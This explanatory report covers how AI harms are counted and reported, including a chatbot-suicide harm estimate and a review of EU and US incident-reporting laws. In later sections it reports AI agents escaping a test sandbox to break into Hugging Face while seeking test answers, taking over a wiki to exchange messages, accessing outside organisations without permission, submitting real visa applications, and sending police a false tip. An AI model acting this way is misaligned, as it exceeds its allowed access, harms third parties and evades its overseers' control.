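Detection and attribution are only the first two of six filters that Mengesha and colleagues describe between a harm and a database. Someone must also record the harm, the record must reach a person who reports it, and the database must pick up the report and accept it as relevant. The losses multiply, so if 90% of the cases of one harm get through each filter, 53% reach the database. If 50% of the cases of another harm get through each filter, fewer than 2% reach it.

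A death caused by a driverless car in an American city is easily counted as an AI incident, because a regulator investigates it and reporters write about it in English. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where the press doesn't publish in English. No single borrower can afford to pursue the matter, and the lender may replace the model before anyone notices the pattern.

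The classified data is broadly consistent with such filtering. Systems that generate video, voice or images account for about half of reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. A fake video gives a journalist something to show. An earlier version of the initiative's tracker had no more than three socioeconomic or environmental incidents in any year, an implausibly low measure of AI's effect on people's livelihoods.

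Editors can correct some of this by searching harder, but that also changes the count. At least 15 of the 148 entries from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo. Atherton explains that reports of manipulated videos around an election led editors to search the local press, working backwards in time. The search improved the record, but anyone who read the entries as a trend would think that AI harm in Kosovo had risen sharply. Atherton reported in May 2026 that earlier searches of Balkan news had turned up health scams from 2024.

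These delays make charts of incidents by year hard to interpret. One wrongful arrest from June 2021 entered the database only in mid-2026. Our World in Data warns in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* that the figures for past years keep changing. The count for the latest year therefore tends to be too low until the volunteers catch up.

### Three reasons for a count to rise

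Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes three quantities. In simplified form:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms recorded

Suppose a database records 10 incidents involving a chatbot in one year and 30 in the next. The table shows four changes that could each explain the increase.

| | Conversations | Harms per million conversations | Share recorded | Actual harms | Recorded incidents |
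|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 100 | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |
| More people use it | 30 million | 100 | 1% | 3,000 | 30 |
| It becomes more dangerous | 10 million | 300 | 1% | 3,000 | 30 |
| Journalists take an interest | 10 million | 100 | 3% | 1,000 | 30 |
| It becomes safer but far more popular | 60 million | 50 | 1% | 3,000 | 30 |

The OECD partly corrects incident counts by comparing them with the volume of all AI news. It reports that incidents have been getting more attention but have fallen as a share of AI news. However, the amount of news is a poor measure of exposure. If a stock market boom doubled the total amount of AI news while incident coverage stayed the same, the share would halve even if AI were no safer. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* tracks how coverage shifts among 14 themes and has a similar limitation. A surge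 of stories about child safety would reduce the share for privacy even if the number of people suffering privacy harms stayed the same.

Analysts can judge trends in harm much better when companies have to report harms and someone measures how much the systems are used. US companies must report certain crashes of driverless cars, and Mengesha and colleagues found 537 relevant reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The number of reported crashes therefore nearly doubled, but the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles.

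The 2025 mileage is a rough extrapolation from milestones that Waymo, the largest operator, has announced. It depends on Waymo's share of all driverless miles, which the researchers estimate at between 49% and 68%. At 68%, the industry would have driven fewer miles and the 2025 rate would be about 7.5, still an improvement.

### Estimating harmful conversations about suicide

The framework's main example concerns chatbots' replies to people who are thinking about suicide or self-harm, for which nobody has figures as good as these. Mengesha and colleagues begin by writing a "monitoring question", which fixes what they are counting:

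- **Subject:** conversations between people in the United States and AI chatbots
- **Opportunity:** the user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm
- **Risk event:** the chatbot encourages such thoughts or behaviour, or fails to discourage them
- **Timeframe:** one calendar year

They then searched the databases for a lower bound, since the true number of harms can't be smaller than the number on record. A language model found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024, each describing one harm. For 2025 it found 12 entries and estimated that they covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Two entries accounted for almost all of the increase. One was about an OpenAI statement on how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other was about chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harms such as suicide. Only six of the 12 entries described individual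 cases.

Matching entries in the OECD's monitor rose from eight in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one harm remained for 2024 and four for 2025.

These numbers are far too small to be realistic totals, so the researchers made a separate estimate from proxies, published figures that stand in for the ones they needed:

1. **Count ChatGPT's users.** ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users worldwide in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. The researchers filled in the months between.
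2. **Extend this to all chatbots in the United States.** About 18% of ChatGPT's users are American. The researchers scaled up their number using ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main AI services, which fell from about 75% to 60%. This gave 34 million weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
3. **Estimate the relevant conversations.** They assumed that 0.15% of these users had one each week, based on OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT.
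4. **Estimate how many went wrong.** From OpenAI's tests of its default models, they assumed failure rates of 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

For January 2024, this gives 51,000 relevant conversations a week, of which about 31,000 were harmful. The table shows the yearly totals.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
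| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times as high |

Mengesha and colleagues classify this trend as "mitigating", which means that exposure rose while harm per exposure fell. They would have called it "escalating" if both had risen. Even so, by this estimate there were 1.6 million more harmful conversations in 2025 than in 2024.

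The yearly totals also don't show changes within a year. On the same assumptions, harmful conversations rose from about 31,000 a week in January 2024 to roughly 150,000 in July 2025, then fell back to about 29,000 in December. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within one period.

### What the probabilities mean

The researchers used simulations to account for uncertainty. They assumed that each harm estimate was probably within a factor of two of the truth and each exposure estimate within a factor of 1.5. The simulations gave 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating.

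The 58.6% is lower than the simulated chance that chatbots became safer per conversation. With these inputs, harm per exposure falls in about 82% of simulations, rises in about 14% and hardly changes in the rest. The method subtracts 14 from 82 and counts the difference, about 68%, as classifiable. It then splits that share between mitigating and escalating in the same proportions as the simulations, and counts the rest as unclassifiable. This is a reasonable way to express doubt about the direction of a trend, but the allowances for error are the researchers' rough judgements, so the decimal places mean very little.

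### How much depends on ChatGPT

The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by a failure rate, so harm per exposure is the average failure rate. If the 0.15% figure or the American share of users is wrong, both totals will be wrong, but the fall from 60% to 33% will barely change, because it comes almost entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own models.

Those tests are the weakest part of the estimate, because OpenAI made them deliberately difficult. Suppose that only a tenth of real conversations are as difficult, and that the others go wrong 2% of the time whichever model replies. Then there would have been about 310,000 harmful conversations in 2024 and 610,000 in 2025. Harm per exposure would still have fallen, from 7.8% to 5.1%, but the published totals would be about seven times too high, an error too large for a factor-of-two allowance to cover.

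The test results also have gaps. OpenAI published some of them only as charts or relative improvements, and it gave none for models before GPT-4o. The researchers assumed a 60% failure rate for those models too.

Another problem is that the calculation treats ChatGPT as representative of every other chatbot. By the end of 2025, its competitors had about 40% of chatbot web traffic, and Google had published no comparable figures for Gemini by May 2026. Suppose ChatGPT accounted for 65% of the relevant conversations in 2025 and its competitors continued to fail 60% of the time. Harm per exposure would have fallen only to about 43%, and there would have been 5.1 million harmful conversations. The trend would still count as mitigating, but all of the improvement would have come from OpenAI.

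An average across all chatbots also gives little information about the people who may be at greatest risk. Most of the suicides that made headlines involved teenagers. Character.AI, which had about 45 million monthly users in 2025, is popular with teenagers and tends to agree with its users. ChatGPT's test scores can't show whether Character.AI became safer. Mengesha and colleagues suggest separate analyses of teenagers and of services like Character.AI.

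The remaining proxies mainly affect the totals. OpenAI's 0.15% describes ChatGPT users worldwide in 2025, but the researchers applied it to Americans using any chatbot throughout both years. If people confided in chatbots less in 2024 than in 2025, exposure more than tripled. The figure also covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the monitoring question includes self-harm, so both totals for exposure could be too low. Website traffic only roughly measures the number of users because it leaves out phone apps.

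The AI Incident Database provides little independent support for the estimate. One of the two entries that pushed its 2025 figure above 10,000 was about OpenAI's statistics, which were probably also the source of the 0.15%. The researchers' software is also supposed to leave the trend undetermined when either year has fewer than three matching entries, and 2024 had only two.

The most defensible conclusion is that ChatGPT's replies in difficult conversations improved during 2025, while many more people had such conversations. The estimate of 4 million harmful conversations is much less reliable. Even if it were accurate, it would count bad replies, and nobody knows how many of those led someone to self-harm.

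### Harms that the method could not classify

Mengesha and colleagues studied three more questions and could not classify the trend in any of them. One was how many large financial firms suffered data breaches from AI-enabled cyberattacks. In Verizon's yearly reports, confirmed breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Verizon didn't know the size of the firm in about 70% of the sector's breaches, so the fall among large firms may not be real. No source recorded which breaches involved AI. Exposure was even harder to estimate, because attackers don't announce their attempts and firms often deal with failed attacks privately.

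The AI Incident Database had six entries for 2022 and six for 2024 on wrongful arrests after a mistaken facial recognition match. The 2022 entries involved six people, while the 2024 entries involved between 15 and 71, so harm may have increased even though the number of entries did not. State and local police run most facial recognition searches, but nobody keeps a complete record of them. Researchers instead estimated the share of places where police use the technology, extrapolating from data that ended in 2020. By that measure, a police force that runs one search a year adds as much exposure as one that runs thousands.

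The third question was about investment scams that use deepfakes. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025. Around 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but victims may not realise that a video was fake. The FBI's 2025 report was the first with a section on AI, so the researchers had no equivalent figure for 2024. Exposure would be the number of scam attempts, including those that people ignored, and nobody counts them. The researchers suspected that attempts had grown faster than losses, but thought the evidence was too weak to be confident.

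There is also no exposure figure for estimating how many applicants over 50 lose interviews each year because of a general assistant, and the news-based databases are unlikely to supply even a lower bound on that number. The closest case among the AI Incident Database's entries for May to July 2026 is an allegation that Eightfold's hiring tools secretly scored job applicants, but those tools are single-purpose products.

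## Which harms must be reported to the authorities?

Databases built from news reports contain only harms that are already public, but a reporting law can oblige a company to disclose an event that no outsider knows about. The European Union and several American states have passed such laws for AI. Most of them cover either systems with a high-risk purpose or catastrophic failures of the most powerful models. The missing interviews don't fit easily into either group.

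### Who has to report what

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, sometimes the deployer | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 2 to 15 days | National market surveillance authority |
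| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Provider of one of the most powerful general-purpose models | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days | EU AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Governor's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, an authority such as the police |
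| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developer | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | State authorities |
| California's SB 243 | Operator of a companion chatbot | None, because the report is annual | Every year from July 2027 | State Office of Suicide Prevention |

Both EU duties depend on the Act's definition of a "serious incident", which covers harm that an AI system causes "directly or indirectly". Companies have complained that many of its terms are vague, according to DLA Piper (2025). 2B Advice's *Serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that deployers must also report in some cases, such as when they have safety information that the provider lacks.

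Article 72 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to look for problems by collecting and analysing data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The vendor of a résumé-scoring tool might find a gap in scores between age groups this way before any applicant complained.

These two articles have little practical effect yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, July 2026). The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

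Article 55 was not delayed. The AI Office gained formal powers to enforce it on 2 August 2026, although providers generally have another year to make older models comply, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets the reporting deadlines. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harms.

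California's SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier" models, which it defines by the enormous amount of computing used to train them. A critical safety incident must be one of the following:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to the model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- the developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
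- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

California's law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. New York's lawmakers originally wanted companies to report even potential harm, according to San Francisco Public Press. But the laws that take effect in New York and Illinois at the start of 2027 use essentially the same definition as California's, according to Fischer and Presta (2026) in *AI Goes Off Script*.

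The public will see very little of this information. California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. The EU doesn't routinely publish incident reports either.

### The federal process

Fischer and Presta write that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report when their AI agents break into other systems. The White House began to change this in October 2026, when its new Super Intelligence Force declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process.

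The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. Hoefer gives the example of an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications.

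The federal guidance's definition is broader than California's in that it doesn't require an injury, but it covers only agents that exceed their instructions. It would not cover an assistant that ranks applicants unfairly, because the assistant has done what the recruiter asked.

### Applicants who lost their interviews

If the ten recruiters work in Europe, the missing interviews could in principle count as a serious incident once the high-risk rules apply, because age discrimination in hiring breaches EU law. The recruiters' part in the decisions wouldn't prevent this. Seghir and van den Broek explain that, under the European Commission's draft guidance, AI can count as a cause if it nudges a person towards a harmful choice.

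Fifty lost interviews at one employer may be too few to require a report. The guidance limits this category of reportable harm to infringements that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). If the same model had the same effect at a hundred employers, 5,000 people would have lost interviews. That would be a much stronger case for reporting, but no single employer could see the total.

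It is also unclear who would have to report. If the assistant's maker has ruled out hiring as an intended purpose, the employer could take on the provider's duties and have to report a gap it doesn't know exists. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* states that the rules for the most powerful models cover threats to fundamental rights, so the maker might have a separate duty under Article 55, but it doesn't know who got an interview.

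In the United States, the gap is not a critical safety incident under any of the three state laws. Federal law forbids employers to discriminate by age but doesn't require them to report such a gap if they discover it.

### A suicide after months of conversations

The EU rules would probably cover a death like Adam Raine's if it happened in Europe. The Code's ten-day deadline applies even when a provider only reasonably suspects that its model contributed to a death. But the provider may not learn of the death until the family sues, and it can dispute the connection, as OpenAI does in Adam's case.

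SB 53 would probably not cover a death linked to a chatbot's dangerous replies in an ordinary conversation. The law includes a single death only if it results from interference with a model's weights or from loss of control, and a chatbot that gives such replies hasn't obviously escaped its developer's control. A provider could therefore know of several suicides linked to its chatbot without having to report them.

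California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires operators of "companion chatbots" to publish their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. The law defines these as chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Character.AI is an obvious example, while ChatGPT's status is more debatable because people use it for so much else. From July 2027, operators must also tell the state how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year, and the state will publish the data. New York's law on AI companions requires operators to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to help, but not to tell the state how often they do so.

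A count of referrals is a poor measure of harm. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. If SB 243's reporting duty had applied, those messages could have added more than 100 to the annual total, which would not have included his death. The state would learn more if operators also reported any deaths they knew of and their number of users, as a rough measure of how many people were exposed.

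### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were apparently looking for the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the test.

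OpenAI missed warnings before the Hugging Face breach. An internal team saw models reaching the open internet in late May, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. If companies had been required to report near misses, a regulator might have learned of the problem before the breach.

California decided that OpenAI didn't have to report even the breach. A state official told lawmakers in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. SB 53's exclusion for safety evaluations, which KQED points out, covers only deceptive behaviour in a test designed to produce it, and OpenAI was testing hacking. But nobody was killed or injured, so the official's conclusion is understandable.

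In the EU, OpenAI did report the breach to the AI Office, though lawyers disagree about whether it had to. The breach didn't clearly cause any of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission has said that the term includes cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta note that this guidance isn't binding.

The Act also exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) concludes that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules for this reason. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI did have to report it, but that future incidents may escape the rules. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that how this applies when a model breaks out of a closed test is unclear. A model that breaks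 into people's systems affects them in the same way whether or not it is on the market, so market release is a poor basis for deciding which incidents must be reported.

Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office had judged the information from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and formally requested more. In a separate case, an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission is investigating both companies. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

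Outsiders can't easily check what companies have reported. After OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and used it to exchange messages, published accounts differed on whether OpenAI had reported the incident. On 8 September, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) stated that the Commission had confirmed receiving a report about it. Ten days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had not reported it. If the AI Office published even a list of reports with dates and one-line descriptions, readers could tell which account was right.

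### Harms that fall between the rules

Rules for particular sectors usually depend on what a product is for, while the state frontier laws depend mainly on how severe an event is. A general assistant can therefore cause ordinary harm that neither requires its maker to report. For example, if a medical device recommends the wrong dose and seriously injures a patient, its manufacturer must report the injury to the US regulator. The maker of a general assistant that gives the same advice usually has no such duty, because it doesn't sell the assistant as a medical device.

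*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by California's governor, recommended a broader approach called adverse event reporting, which collects evidence of harm after a model's release. Existing regulators could then act on much of this evidence, often without new powers over AI. For example, an employment regulator could investigate reports of biased rankings under the discrimination laws it already enforces.

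Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53's limited scope, praising its focus on demonstrated risks. A narrow law is easier to obey. But wrong medical advice and unfair hiring are among the best-demonstrated risks of AI, so this argument is also a reason for lawmakers to cover them.

### Lessons from aviation, railways and hospitals

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied reporting in nine American industries and identified seven choices that anyone designing a reporting system has to make. The table compares SB 53 and NASA's voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on each choice.

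| Choice | SB 53 | ASRS |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Mainly to hold companies accountable | To learn from mistakes |
| Who reports, and to whom | Developers and members of the public, to a state office | Pilots, controllers and other aviation workers, to NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety | Safety |
| How far the danger must have gone | Usually actual harm | Hazards and near misses are enough |
| Mandatory or voluntary | Mandatory for developers | Voluntary |
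| Anonymity | The state knows which company reported | NASA removes identifying details |
| What happens next | State review and an annual summary | Warnings and feedback about hazards |

The goal of a reporting system affects most of the other choices in its design. Protection from penalties encourages pilots to report, but a regulator that wants to hold an airline accountable needs to know who was responsible. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that governments may need separate systems for learning and accountability.

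Mandatory reporting can reduce harm. One study found that when US states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%. The wording of the laws also mattered. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thief had taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. SB 53 leaves a far larger gap by requiring death or injury.

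Voluntary systems can collect much more information, but only if people trust them. In aviation, ASRS has received over 2 million reports since 1975. The US railway regulator copied the model and also had NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. AI may be more like the railways than aviation. Its developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details, and few of their employees belong to unions, which help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes. A sensible compromise would be to require reports of serious harm and accept voluntary reports of everything else.

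Near misses deserve special attention because they are common. In one hospital study, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, while 82% caused no harm. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that governments make AI companies report near misses, including those during training and testing. The EU's Code requires less. According to Hennis, its signatories must consider near misses when they reassess their own risks, but the Act does not mention near misses.

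An AI provider may never hear about some near misses, such as a chatbot's dosing error that a pharmacist catches. Aviation accepts incident reports from many sources. By one estimate, 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the regulator, and at least ten other reporting systems supplement the main one. Consumers rarely contact a government. In a European survey, 81% of those who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, and only 10% told a public authority. A reporting law for AI assistants could therefore require AI providers to pass on serious complaints from users.

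Anonymous reporting would protect an employee such as the recruiter who notices an odd ranking, but investigators couldn't ask her which prompt she used. With a confidential system, an independent body can contact her and then remove her name before sharing the report.

Someone also has to find out why an incident happened. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to an 18-day period starting on 26 June, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. They produced useful evidence about the agents' behaviour but could not assess OpenAI's conduct.

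In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation accidents but does not regulate airlines. GovAI wants independent investigations of serious AI incidents and near misses, and rules on what data companies must preserve. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An annual audit can check a company's procedures, but it can't replace an investigation that begins while the logs still exist.

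### Cost, volume and legal risk

The usual objection to broader duties is that they would burden companies and flood regulators with trivial reports. Wei and Heim accept that a threshold can be too low. The workload depends heavily on how a near miss is defined. One estimate from healthcare puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. If AI companies had 20 serious incidents a year, that ratio would mean up to 6,000 near misses. At half an hour each, a regulator could read them all in 3,000 hours, which is roughly two people's work for a year. But if every blocked command counted as a near miss, a company running millions of agents could produce 6,000 in a single morning.

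Companies can also save effort by reporting in stages. The EU allows a short initial report with details to follow, so a provider can report before it finishes investigating. OpenAI has admitted that it should have done this after one of its agents breached an Australian government health statistics portal. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach, then emailed a general public inbox.

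The legal risk of reporting is harder to deal with. A candid report states what failed and what engineers knew at the time, and Hoefer notes that this could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. The Code of Practice addresses this by stating that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". GovAI suggests that governments pilot safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and honestly.

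A safe harbour that kept a company's own records out of court would protect the company by denying evidence to the people harmed. The Raine family's case against OpenAI, for example, relies on the company's moderation scores. Lawmakers could instead protect only the report and leave the underlying records available as evidence. This would reassure companies less, but they would lose little by reporting, since a court could obtain the same records anyway.

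A company can also avoid reporting by not looking for problems. Matias and Zhang warn that New York's law gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting. Even an honest company may be slow to notice a problem. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. A 15-day deadline that started at discovery would have made little difference, because nearly all the delay came before Anthropic detected the problem.

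A duty to monitor, like the one in Article 72, addresses this problem. Lawmakers could extend it to common uses of general assistants, including those the provider has not declared. A provider that found many people using its assistant to screen job applicants would then have to test it on résumés with altered dates and report any large bias, even if it never learned who had lost an interview.
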